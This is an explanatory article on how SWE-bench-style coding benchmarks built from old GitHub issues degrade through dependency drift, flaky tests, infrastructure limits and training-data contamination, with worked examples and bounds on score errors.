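# Contamination and staleness in SWE-bench-style benchmarks built from old GitHub issues

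## How an old GitHub fix becomes a test for an AI agent

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI agents that write software. Each task began as a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source project dealt with long ago. The agent gets the report and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to change the code so that the project's automated tests pass. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, was 80.9%. OpenAI reports this figure in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but argues against relying on it.

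Over those years, the tasks stayed the same but the software packages that the old code needs kept changing, which can break the tests. The fixes had been public all along and ended up in the training data of the models that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The scores matter outside research because AI companies act on them. Companies began to report Verified scores routinely when announcing new frontier models, and OpenAI did so until it stopped in 2026. OpenAI also used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for tracking dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. For tracking risk, a score that is too low is arguably worse than one that is too high, because it makes a capable model look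 safer than it is.

### One task, from ticket to verdict

On 8 June 2019 Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported a small waste of effort to the developers of Django, a Python framework for building websites. A Django site can offer several ways to log in, so the standard login routine sometimes runs without a username or a password, because the visitor's credentials were meant for a different method. The routine carried on regardless. It searched the database for a user with no name, found nobody, and then ran the password hasher, a deliberately expensive calculation. Augustin suggested leaving the routine early:

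```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Programmers call such a report an *issue*. GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source code, has its own issue tracker, but Django uses a separate one. A *repository* holds a project's files and the full history of changes to them. Each recorded change is a *commit*, and anyone can restore the files to their state at any commit. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge new commits into the project. Pull request 11451 contained Augustin's change, and a Django developer committed it on 10 June, two days after the report.

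Four years later the fix became the task django__django-11451. Jimenez and colleagues gathered 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects and kept the merged ones that named an issue they resolved and also edited at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates. A script then split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other changes became the *gold patch*, the reference solution. For the Django task, the gold patch is the two lines above. The repository snapshot is the commit the pull request was built on, so the agent starts from the code Augustin complained about.

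The prompt consists of the issue's title and description, plus any comments older than the first commit of the pull request. This cutoff is meant to exclude discussion of the solution, but it doesn't help when the reporter has already written the solution into the description, as Augustin did. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that suggested fixes are fairly common in the benchmark and defends them as a normal part of real bug reports, against critics who call them leaks. Such fixes do seem realistic, but this one makes the task easy.

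For each candidate, Jimenez and colleagues then installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are *fail-to-pass tests*, and they discarded any candidate without one. Tests that passed both times are *pass-to-pass tests*, which check that a fix doesn't break something else. This left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

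Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a later copy of Django's tests, shows the difference. One test tries to log in with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password, and each time it requires zero database queries and zero password hashes. The code of 8 June 2019 fails this test, and Augustin's two added lines are enough to make it pass. Another test logs a user in by email address, on a site where the email serves as the username. The login routine has to look up the email before it can tell whether a username is missing. If Augustin's two lines came before that lookup instead of after it, the routine would reject a user who supplied valid credentials. The email test would catch this mistake, even though the issue never mentions email.

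Django's code relies on other packages, its *dependencies*, and code from 2019 may not work with the packages or the Python version of 2026. Since June 2024, SWE-bench has therefore used a program called Docker to run each task in a *container*, a sealed-off file system with its own operating system files, Python version and packages. The stored template for a container is called an *image*. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a set of ready-made images, describes them as having three layers: a base that all tasks share, an environment with the Python version and most dependencies, and the repository at the right commit. The 850 Django tasks in the full benchmark share 12 environments. This sharing dates from the original design, in which Jimenez and colleagues wrote one installation recipe by hand for each release of a project, because writing one for every task would have been too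 much work.

The model also needs a *scaffold* to act inside the container. This is the program around the model that gives it tools, prompts and limits, such as a command to open a file or a cap on the number of steps. The choice of scaffold greatly affects scores. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI found that published results for GPT-4 ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Partly for this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench also run all models in one minimal scaffold that provides only a command line.

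When the agent has finished, the grading program applies its changes to a clean copy of the snapshot, together with the tests, which the agent has not seen. Write $F_i$ for the fail-to-pass tests of task $i$ and $P_i$ for its pass-to-pass tests. With $N$ tasks in the set, the score is

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{resolve rate} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

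There is no partial credit, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one of 51 older tests gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure, and so does a patch that still will not apply after one automatic attempt to repair its formatting. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* separately counts likely infrastructure failures in the container, such as a browser that never started, but those tasks stay in $N$ and still score zero.

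### From 2,294 tasks to 500

The original filters were mostly automatic, and they let through many tasks that an agent could not fairly be expected to solve. In 2024 OpenAI, working with the benchmark's creators, had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 random tasks from the full set. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue text left open and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a correct solution. A 2 or 3 from any developer on either scale removed the task.

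Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an *underspecified prompt*, a description that omits behaviour the hidden tests require, and 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. These and other defects disqualified 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI removed a task if even one of its three reviewers flagged it, so the true share of bad tasks is probably lower, as OpenAI acknowledged. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the rest at random. The resulting 500 tasks are SWE-bench Verified.

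GPT-4o's best score in OpenAI's tests rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, since Verified has proportionally fewer long ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had mainly removed impossible tasks.

Other groups have since applied the same method to other programming languages, to issues with screenshots and to longer tasks, such as those in SWE-bench Pro. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 133 studies in the area. But most of the evidence on how these benchmarks age concerns the original Python tasks, especially those in SWE-bench Verified.

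### Old tasks from a few projects

Half of the tasks in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest were about 12 years old when Brand and Denain examined the set in June 2025. Neither the age of Augustin's 2019 ticket nor the size of his fix is unusual. The original reviewers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and the gold patches for these tasks change five lines on average, which leaves little to memorise.

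The tasks also come from very few projects. Django supplies nearly half of Verified, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. In the full benchmark, Django's share is 37%, while Flask, another web framework, contributes 11 of the 2,294 tasks.

Nobody set out to build a Django benchmark. The imbalance is mostly a product of the filters, as the counts that Jimenez and colleagues published make clear. They collected almost as many pull requests from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, as from Django:

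| Project | Pull requests collected | Candidates | Final tasks | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 5.0% |
| matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 1.1% |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 | 1.5% |

Django's pull requests more often named an issue and included tests, and the resulting candidates also passed the trial runs more often. The set therefore over-represents projects with these habits. For a study of ageing, this matters because the 500 tasks are far from independent. A package update that breaks one of the shared Django environments can spoil many tasks at once, and a model trained on much of Django's history has an advantage on nearly half the set.

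### Two ways for a task to age

*Staleness* is a fixed task set's loss of validity as software, tools and working practices change. Its most mechanical form is *dependency drift*, a change over time in the packages that the same instructions install or in the outside services that the tests use. The recipe that Epoch AI prints for one group of Django tasks lists the package asgiref in version 3.3.2 or newer, so the version installed depends on when someone builds the image. If a new version breaks an old pass-to-pass test, every solution to that task gets zero under the scoring rule, including Augustin's own. In 2024, OpenAI listed unreliable environments as one reason the benchmark underestimated models. Staleness can also change what a score means without changing the score, when a high score shows skill at a kind of work that few programmers still do.

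*Contamination* is a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to a task's solution or to material that reveals it. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023 and proposed continually adding tasks more recent than any model's training data. Several regularly refreshed benchmarks have adopted this idea, but SWE-bench Verified has kept the same fixed pool of old issues.

The Django task is an example. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue's title, but not the repository, and the model wrote Augustin's condition word for word. It placed the two lines above the email lookup, where they would fail the email test, although OpenAI presents the output as the exact gold patch. Contamination therefore does not guarantee a pass, but an agent that has memorized the condition has a considerable head start if it can also read the file and run its own tests.

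Staleness often lowers a score and contamination usually raises it, so the two errors can offset each other and go unnoticed. In an invented example, an agent can work out correct fixes for 350 of the 500 tasks, a true rate of 70%. Broken environments reject 30 of these fixes, but the agent remembers the answers to 30 other tasks that it could not have solved by reasoning, so the reported score is still 70%. Repairing the environments without addressing the contamination would raise the score to 76%, six points above the true rate.

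## How the software around an old repository stops working

A Python project lists the packages it depends on, and an installer called pip downloads them from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. Most lines in the list don't specify an exact version. A line may give only a package's name, or a name and a minimum version, and pip then installs the newest release that fits. Because new releases keep appearing, pip can install different versions from the same list years later.

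This arrangement is sensible for a live project. Developers usually want recent packages for their security fixes, and if a new release breaks something, they find out early and change their own code. The code in a benchmark task can't be updated this way, because it has to stay exactly as it was before the issue was fixed.

### One recipe, five build dates

Epoch AI prints the scripts that set up django__django-13371, a task that one of its engineers picked at random from the middle of the Django set. They include these lines:

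```
conda create -n testbed python=3.6 -y
asgiref >= 3.3.2
argon2-cffi >= 16.1.0
```

The first line creates an environment with Python 3.6, using another installer called conda. The other two belong to the list that pip then works through. Asgiref is a small package that lets ordinary Python code and asynchronous code, which can wait for several things at once, call each other. The release notes of asgiref (2022) give the date of each version, so one can work out what pip would install on a given day:

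| Day of the build | Newest asgiref that fits | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | none | The newest release is 3.3.1, so the build stops |
| 5 April 2021 | 3.3.2 | Converting the wrong type of function raises an error |
| 20 April 2021 | 3.3.4 | One of these errors is now only a warning, because the check was unreliable |
| 28 June 2021 | 3.4.0 | A new check for deadlocks sometimes raises false alarms |
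| 5 December 2026 | 3.4.1 | The false alarms are fixed |

Any of these changes can break a Django test, but only if the test depends on the behaviour that changed. Most updates probably break nothing. But there are many packages, and each has its own release schedule, so two images built from the same recipe a few months apart can differ in many places.

The build failed in 2020, around the time of the original fix, because asgiref 3.3.2 did not exist yet. Django 3.2 made that the minimum version in April 2021. Hoffmann (2021) noted in *[python-django] requries asgiref >= 3.3.2* that some Django applications on Arch Linux, which still shipped an older asgiref, reported the missing version. Since all tasks from one release share a recipe, the one for 3.2 also has to serve earlier fixes that developers merged while 3.2 was still in progress. For those tasks, the environment was a later approximation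 of what the developers had, in which the tests happened to give the right results.

Drift can end when packages drop support for an old Python version. Asgiref dropped Python 3.6 in January 2022 with version 3.5.0, and pip skips releases that don't support the installed Python. Every build of this environment since July 2021 should therefore contain asgiref 3.4.1. Other packages drop old Python versions too, so the oldest environments probably stop changing over time. They can still break if an old release, or the server that hosts it, disappears.

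The usual precaution is to *pin* each package, which means naming one exact version, such as `asgiref == 3.3.4`. Pins also have to cover each package's own dependencies, or pip will again choose the newest versions of those. According to Epoch AI, the SWE-bench build files generally contain no pins.

### What each layer downloads

All three layers of an image depend on outside servers, but not to the same degree.

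The base layer starts from Ubuntu 22.04, a version of the Linux operating system, and adds system packages with Ubuntu's installer, apt. Ubuntu keeps publishing updates under the same version number, so the result of both steps depends on when the build runs. The build then downloads the exact version of conda named in the recipe from its maker's website, but this step will fail if the file moves to another address.

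In the environment layer, conda fetches Python 3.6 and a compatible version of pip, and pip fetches the packages on the list. The asgiref line takes effect here. SWE-bench (2024) reports about 60 environment images for the whole benchmark.

Building the instance layer downloads the Django repository from GitHub, with its full history, and resets it to the commit the task is based on. Git, the program that manages the history, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so this step, unlike the others, is guaranteed to produce either exactly the right files or an error. Pip then installs the project and anything this commit needs that the environment lacks.

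Some instance layers download far more. The script for one matplotlib task upgrades every installed Ubuntu package to its newest version, then adds image and video tools and a large part of the typesetting system LaTeX. Epoch AI noticed this because the layer took up 1.9 gigabytes. Two tasks from the same matplotlib release can therefore get different system software if someone builds them on different days. This could change test results, because many matplotlib tests compare a newly drawn chart with a stored image, and a small change in how the system renders text can make the two differ.

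The packages inside a stored image don't change. By default, the current grading program downloads stored images and builds new ones only on request, according to SWE-bench's *swebench 5.0.2* (2026). Epoch AI instead uses images that follow the recipes in version 2.1.0 of the program, from October 2024, according to its page on its own SWE-bench runs.

A perfectly preserved container image can still give different test results years later because it contains only files. A running container uses the host machine's clock, network connection and kernel (the core of the operating system). The results can change, for example, if a test depends on the current date or contacts a website.

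### Epoch AI's rebuild

Epoch AI tried to build the whole benchmark from its recipes, and 2,290 of the 2,294 images succeeded, including all 500 for Verified. It doesn't say why the other four failed. For ARM processors, the type in recent Macs, it built only 1,819 images and did not test them. Part of the reason for the lower count may be that few old packages have ready-made ARM versions.

The rebuild also ran into a problem unrelated to new releases. Pip normally keeps a copy of every file it downloads, which wastes space in an image. The standard way to prevent this is to set the option `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR` to 1. The engineer did so, tried it on a few images, and started the full build. Some of the images then crashed with an obscure error inside pip. The base layer contains a recent pip, but conda installs a second one in the environment layer, and its age depends on the Python version.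 The image for a Django task from 2015 has Python 3.5 and pip 10, and every pip before version 19 crashes when the option is 1. The engineer fixed this by setting the option to 0, which looks as if it would leave the cache on but turns it off in both old and new versions.

In this case the old software behaved as it always had, and a present-day habit caused the problem. Anyone who maintains these images has to know, or rediscover, how tools worked ten years ago. Epoch AI says its engineer lost a day to this problem.

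An installation success rate of 99.8% shows only that the installers ran to the end, so drift may still matter. A package can install without errors and still behave differently from the one the tests were written for. Detecting this requires running the tests with the gold patch applied.

### Tasks that build but still fail

An appendix to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve tasks from Verified that Poolside, a company that trains coding models, repaired or worked around while running several benchmarks at scale. Epoch AI had built images for all of Verified, so its rebuild would not have revealed the problems with these twelve. The problems had quite different causes.

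The simplest case is sphinx-8475, a task from the documentation generator Sphinx. Its tests use an address at w3.org, which now returns a 403 error (access refused), so the tests fail. A byte-identical image or pinned versions can't prevent this, because the benchmark's maintainers don't control the website.

The task astropy-7606, from a library for astronomers, fails because of a test's name, though the software itself may work perfectly. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, can repeat one test with several inputs, and it labels each repetition in square brackets. The benchmark's answer key lists a test called `test_compose_roundtrip[]`, but in Poolside's environment pytest named it `test_compose_roundtrip[unit0]`. The key presumably comes from a run with a different pytest version. A missing test counts as failed, so no patch can pass.

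The third task, astropy-8872, shows that pinning a version doesn't always prevent failures. Its image pins setuptools, a tool for building and installing Python packages, to version 68.0.0, which produces a deprecation warning. In Harbor, the framework that ran the tests, that warning was enough to fail the task. Poolside went back to version 58.0.0. This isn't strictly drift, because the pin yields the same setuptools every time. The problem is that the pinned version doesn't suit the code, at least in this framework.

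For django-10097, the pass-to-pass tests fail even with the gold patch. The failure occurs when Django tears down its SQLite test database after the tests, and is unrelated to the bug the agent has to fix. Poolside calls this a flake, meaning an intermittent failure, and now ignores it if it exactly matches the failure under the gold patch and nothing else went wrong.

The remaining eight tasks all come from requests, a library for contacting websites. By default, its tests use httpbin.org, a free public service that sometimes returns a server error under heavy load. An evaluator who runs hundreds of containers in parallel may well add to that load, so running the benchmark faster can make the tests fail more often. Poolside set up its own substitute for the service.

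Of the twelve tasks, sphinx-8475 is a clear case of drift and astropy-7606 is a probable one. That is a low number for such old tasks, but the list comes from one company's repairs, and the company may have missed other broken tasks.

Languages other than Python have this problem too. SWE-bench Multilingual includes tasks from tokio, a Rust library for asynchronous programs. One of them, tokio-4384, fails because its dependencies no longer match. To get it working, Poolside had to pin the random-number packages rand, rand_core and getrandom. These packages build on one another, so a version of one works only with certain versions of the next.

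Dependency drift also affects recent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks from 2025, needed repairs for drift in nine tasks by May 2026. If a recipe doesn't fix dependency versions, drift can start with the next release. Poolside found that the benchmark's tasks also rely on outside servers that limit the number of downloads.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which builds new tasks from old code, reports that many old repositories depend on unavailable packages, outdated programming interfaces and missing system libraries. An AI agent worked on each installation to get the existing tests running. Only about 800 of 3,000 candidates for one part of the benchmark, and about 200 of 800 for another, passed both the installation and the checks for stable tests. These counts don't show how many candidates failed because of their environment, but they suggest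 that SWE-bench consists of unusually durable code, since Jimenez and colleagues kept only tasks whose tests still ran in 2023.

### Thirteen months with a Java dataset

Software engineers built collections of old bugs long before anyone tested AI agents on them, mainly to evaluate programs that find or repair bugs automatically. Zhu and Rubio-González (2023), in *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, checked how well five such collections had lasted. All of them contain Java code. In July 2022 they ran the buggy and the fixed version of every bug. The table gives the share for which the buggy version still failed the expected tests, by name, and the fixed version failed none:

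| Collection | Bugs | Still reproducible | How the makers built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | 96.9% | By hand, over eight years |
| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 77.3% | Automatically, with a Docker image for each bug |
| Bears | 251 | 53.4% | Automatically |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | 29.8% | Automatically, as an extension of Defects4J |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 26.2% | Automatically |

Age alone doesn't explain these differences. GrowingBugs was only 15 months old, while BugSwarm was almost three years old. Careful maintenance seems to matter more. Defects4J, for example, distributes the packages it needs from its own server. The figures for Bears and Bugs.jar probably make them look slightly worse than they are, because neither collection lists which Java version its bugs need. Zhu and Rubio-González used Java 8 for both, although some of the bugs came from projects that used Java 7 or older.

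They then tested all 1,795 bugs in BugSwarm about every 12 days for 13 months, and 1,124 of them (62.6%) broke at least once. They counted a bug as broken if anything differed from the original record, including the number of passing tests or the overall build status, which is a stricter standard than the one in the table. The breakage came in bursts, with 14 newly broken bugs in a typical round and 379 in the worst.

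One would expect bursts like this when many projects depend on the same few servers, and the causes confirm it. Zhu and Rubio-González wrote ten patches and applied them 2,948 times, often several to one bug. The most common patch, used 730 times, was for servers that no longer accepted an outdated form of encryption. Another patch, used 679 times, removed unofficial Ubuntu package archives that had vanished and that the bugs turned out not to need. In 392 cases Ubuntu had moved the packages for its 2012 release to a new address, and in 339 the main Java package server had stopped answering unencrypted requests.

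They attribute 44% of the fixes (1,296) to *project dependencies*, the packages that a project's own build tool downloads. The other 56% concern *system dependencies*, such as Ubuntu packages or Java itself, so nearly all the fixes dealt with something that a build fetches from elsewhere.

The asgiref mechanism, in which a minimum version lets in a release that is too new, accounts for only 91 of the 2,948 fixes, all in a single project. Old software in this collection mostly stopped working because its parts had become unreachable, and much less often because of new versions of those parts. Attempts to compile old versions of Java projects, without running any tests, run into the same difficulty. The most common obstacle is a missing external file, and more of these files go missing over time.

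The rate of 62.6% almost certainly doesn't carry over to SWE-bench, because BugSwarm's images download their packages again at every run, while SWE-bench images already contain them. BugSwarm is a better guide to what happens when someone rebuilds SWE-bench from its recipes, though Java and Python projects use different tools and servers.

In a follow-up experiment closer to the situation with stored images, Zhu and Rubio-González saved the necessary packages inside the images of 1,700 bugs and tested them for another eight months. In each round, between about 82% and 87% were reproducible. For 1,257 of these bugs they could cut the network connection entirely, and at least 95% of those were reproducible every time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 1,257 are by definition bugs that can be reproduced without a network. Still, saving the packages clearly didn't prevent every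 failure, and some of the remaining failures came from what the builds and tests looked up while running.

### Drift, flaky tests and faulty machines

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In a single run, flakiness looks the same as drift or a fault in the evaluator's machines.

Poolside's list contains examples of the third. In tokio-6838, one pass-to-pass test failed every time, even before anyone had changed the code, which looks just like drift. The test closes one end of a connection while the other end is still connecting, and expects an error. But the kernel in Poolside's sandbox didn't report that the other end had closed, so the program treated the connection as successful. In micropython-12158, from a compact version of Python for small devices, the tests froze because the sandbox didn't give every parallel thread a turn to run. Neither task had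 aged, and both would presumably have worked on an ordinary machine. Another task, from the Java search library Lucene, failed unusually often because of network errors, so Poolside made it retry more times.

The gold patch can distinguish these problems because it should always pass. If it sometimes passes and sometimes fails in the same image on the same machine, something is flaky. If it always fails on one machine but passes on another, the machine is the cause. If it fails everywhere, one can try an older image. If the older image works, the packages have drifted. If it also fails, though it worked when it was new, the cause must be outside the image, in a website or the clock. This method would put sphinx-8475 in the last group, and the requests tasks would appear flaky, but only on busy days.

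People mostly check for flakiness, by running the tests several times before they publish a task. Chen and colleagues ran each task in BeyondSWE five times. This catches the worst cases, but a task that fails one run in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five in a row ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Repeated runs on one day also can't detect drift that happens later. Bugs.jar ran every bug ten times in 2017, and five years later only about a quarter of them still worked.

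The grading program identifies likely infrastructure failures by searching the log for certain phrases. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which documents the grading code, lists these phrases, including errors about memory or an address that can't be found. The program treats a missing package or a timeout as ambiguous, since a bad patch can also cause these. But it runs this search only if it can't find usable test results. In cases like astropy-7606 and sphinx-8475, the tests run and the log looks normal apart from a missing name or a failed test, so the program records an ordinary failure, as if the agent had written a bad patch.

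Some drift goes unnoticed because it makes tests skip instead of fail. Many projects have tests that skip themselves if an optional package is missing or unsuitable, and the SWE-bench code counts a skipped pass-to-pass test as a success. If a change in the environment causes such a test to skip, the task still appears to work, but an agent can break the feature the test used to check without being marked down.

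## How broken and repaired environments change a score

Most environment faults lower the resolve rate, because they cause correct patches to fail or prevent agents from writing them. Some raise it, such as a missing package that causes tests to be skipped. The size of the effect depends on when the fault occurs and how the evaluator then handles the task.

### Where a fault strikes

If a task's image fails to build, the agent never starts. Counting the task as a failure lowers the score if the agent would have solved it. Dropping it changes the mix of tasks, which can raise or lower the score. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 agents from the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, but three of them have only 443 to 499 runs because of timeouts or infrastructure failures. An agent with 443 runs could score at most 88.6% if the other 57 tasks counted as failures.

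A build fault can also raise scores if it was present when the benchmark's makers recorded which tests must pass. Jimenez and colleagues listed a test only if it passed with the gold patch in their own environment. If a missing package made a valid test fail there, it never became a pass-to-pass test, and agents can break the feature it checks without lowering their scores.

Faults are harder to see while the agent is working. Agents usually try to reproduce the bug, edit the code and run some tests. If those tests crash for an unrelated reason, the agent can't tell whether its patch works. It may submit a guess, or try to fix the unrelated problem and break something else. In one case from *SWE-Next* (2026), a paper on producing coding tasks in bulk, the agent changed the code but a target test kept failing because Python couldn't find the `contextvars` module. Python has included this module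 since version 3.7, so the environment probably used an older version of Python.

An agent can often fix an installation itself, but this uses up its token budget (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation, so the model rereads old output many times. If an agent gets 10,000 tokens of error messages while reinstalling a package and then takes 40 more steps, rereading those messages uses 400,000 tokens. When Epoch AI released its images, it tested three models with a limit of 300,000 tokens per task, counting everything they read or wrote, so the error messages alone would have ended such a run. The models used 100 to 150 million tokens per evaluation, or 200,000 to 300,000 per task, so a typical agent had few tokens to spare. Epoch AI now allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread ones, and the same messages would use 2% of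 the reread allowance.

Repairing a broken package helps only while the agent is working on the issue. The grading program applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the environment, where the package is still broken.

*SWE-Residual* (2026), which starts agents from the state in which another agent left a task, sensibly restarts runs interrupted by network or container failures and never records a grading error as a failed task. But an agent that exhausts its budget fails, even if it used that budget on a broken installation. An exception for such cases would be hard to write, since a better agent might have given up on the installation sooner.

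If a required test always fails during grading, every agent fails that task. This lowers the best agents' scores most, because they would have solved more of the affected tasks. *SWT-Bench* (2024) excluded 311 of the original 2,294 tasks because the gold patch caused errors or didn't reliably pass. An agent graded on all 2,294 tasks in that environment could not reliably have scored above 86.4%.

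Flaky tests cause a correct patch to fail only some of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks. For these tasks, the researchers ran the tests 11 times and used the majority result. If a correct patch passes 80% of the time, majority voting raises its chance of acceptance to 98.8%. If it passes less than half the time, voting lowers that chance.

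The grading program can also return the result for the wrong patch. It stores results by task and run name, so anyone who grades a new patch under an old run name gets the old result, as SWE-bench warns its users. This error can raise or lower a score.

### Leaving out the broken tasks

Many evaluators simply exclude tasks that don't work on their machines. Let $N$ be the full number of tasks and $m$ the number left out. The agent's resolve rate is $r$ on the tasks that remain, and it would be $q$ on the omitted ones if they worked. The rate on the full set is then

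$$R = \frac{(N-m)\,r + m\,q}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R - r = \frac{m}{N}\,(q - r).$$

Nobody knows $q$, but it must lie between 0 and 1, which gives the bounds

$$-\frac{m}{N}\,r \;\le\; R - r \;\le\; \frac{m}{N}\,(1-r).$$

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in Verified, mostly because their tests need network access or their listed packages don't suit the code. This changes an agent's score by at most 3.2 points, and only if the agent solves all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16, or the reverse. An agent that scores 60% on the 484 tasks would score between 58.1% and 61.3% on all 500.

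The actual difference is usually much smaller because it depends on the gap between $q$ and $r$. A task that needs a website isn't necessarily harder than the others, so an agent with access to the website should do about as well on it. Epoch AI checked this using GPT-5 mini's results on the official leaderboard, where the tasks did run. The model scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks and 59.9% with them.

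These two figures are probably swapped. A single run on 500 tasks can only produce multiples of 0.2%, so 59.9% is impossible, and no whole number of successes out of 484 rounds to 59.8%. But 299 out of 500 is 59.8%, and 290 out of 484 rounds to 59.9%. If so, GPT-5 mini solved nine of the 16 omitted tasks, or 56%, close to its rate on the rest. Either way, omitting them changes the score by 0.1 point. If Epoch AI had scored them as failures instead, the result would have been 58.0%, so omitting them is much the better choice.

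Epoch AI also points out that models had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks, each in at least one earlier leaderboard run. This makes the worst case unlikely, but the count of 11 combines the successes of many models. The other five tasks may be very hard, or broken on the official machines too. Either way, leaving out the 16 tasks affects strong models' scores more. If an agent solves 97% of the other 484 tasks and 11 of the 16, the omission raises its score by 0.9 points.

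Other evaluators have left out different numbers of tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excludes 17. In nine of these the tests need the network, and in two the gold patch fails. Epoch AI gives the counts for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in this table:

| Evaluation | Tasks scored | Left out | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
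| *Arctic-SWE* | 483 | 17 | 3.4 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Later Anthropic releases | 500 | 0 | none |

Anthropic's engineers fixed the problem tasks for the later releases, so a score labeled only "SWE-bench Verified" can refer to at least five different sets of tasks.

According to OpenAI, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before it stopped using the benchmark. That gain equals 30 tasks, and the most that Epoch AI's exclusions could change a score is more than half of it. If the 74.9% came from 477 tasks, as in the GPT-5 evaluation, and the 80.9% from all 500, the first score would be between 71.5% and 76.1% on the full set, and the gain between 4.8 and 9.4 points. So omitted tasks could distort the gain considerably but couldn't have produced all of it. Judging by GPT-5 mini's results, the actual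 distortion was probably a few tenths of a point.

A high score limits how many tasks a broken environment can have made impossible. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page that the testing company has since archived, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. If these runs used all 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed 15, so at most 15 can have been impossible in Vals AI's environment. But first and third place are only four tasks apart, so a few faulty environments could easily change the order.

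### Machine size and luck

An environment with the right packages can still give an agent too little memory. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026), Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic's scores hadn't matched the public leaderboard, and infrastructure errors had affected as many as 6% of tasks. The benchmark specifies the memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

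Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all:

| Setting | Runs with infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| Exactly the specified resources | 5.8% |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

The success rate rose by six points between the strict resource limit and no limit, but it hardly changed up to three times the specified resources. Most runs that had crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Between three times the specified resources and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while successes rose by almost four. The extra memory made the tasks easier because agents could install large packages or run heavy test suites.

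In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory during this installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and never hit the limit. The memory limit therefore partly determines which model looks better.

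On SWE-bench the effect was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That number is uncertain because agents' scores vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on Verified in two scaffolds and at two temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words), with ten runs for each of the 12 combinations. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the gap didn't disappear at temperature 0, which in theory removes chance.

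The standard deviation in these experiments was often around 1.5 points for one run of 500 tasks. If Anthropic's runs varied as much, the difference between two averages of 2,270 attempts would have a standard error of roughly one point. An effect of 1.54 points would then be only suggestive, though the steady rise in scores with each increase in memory makes it more convincing.

By the same calculation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The six-point gain that OpenAI reports is almost three times that, so chance and machine size probably don't explain it, although the best score at any moment is more likely than most to be lucky. They may explain the small steps within the gain. Segato advises scepticism about any lead below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

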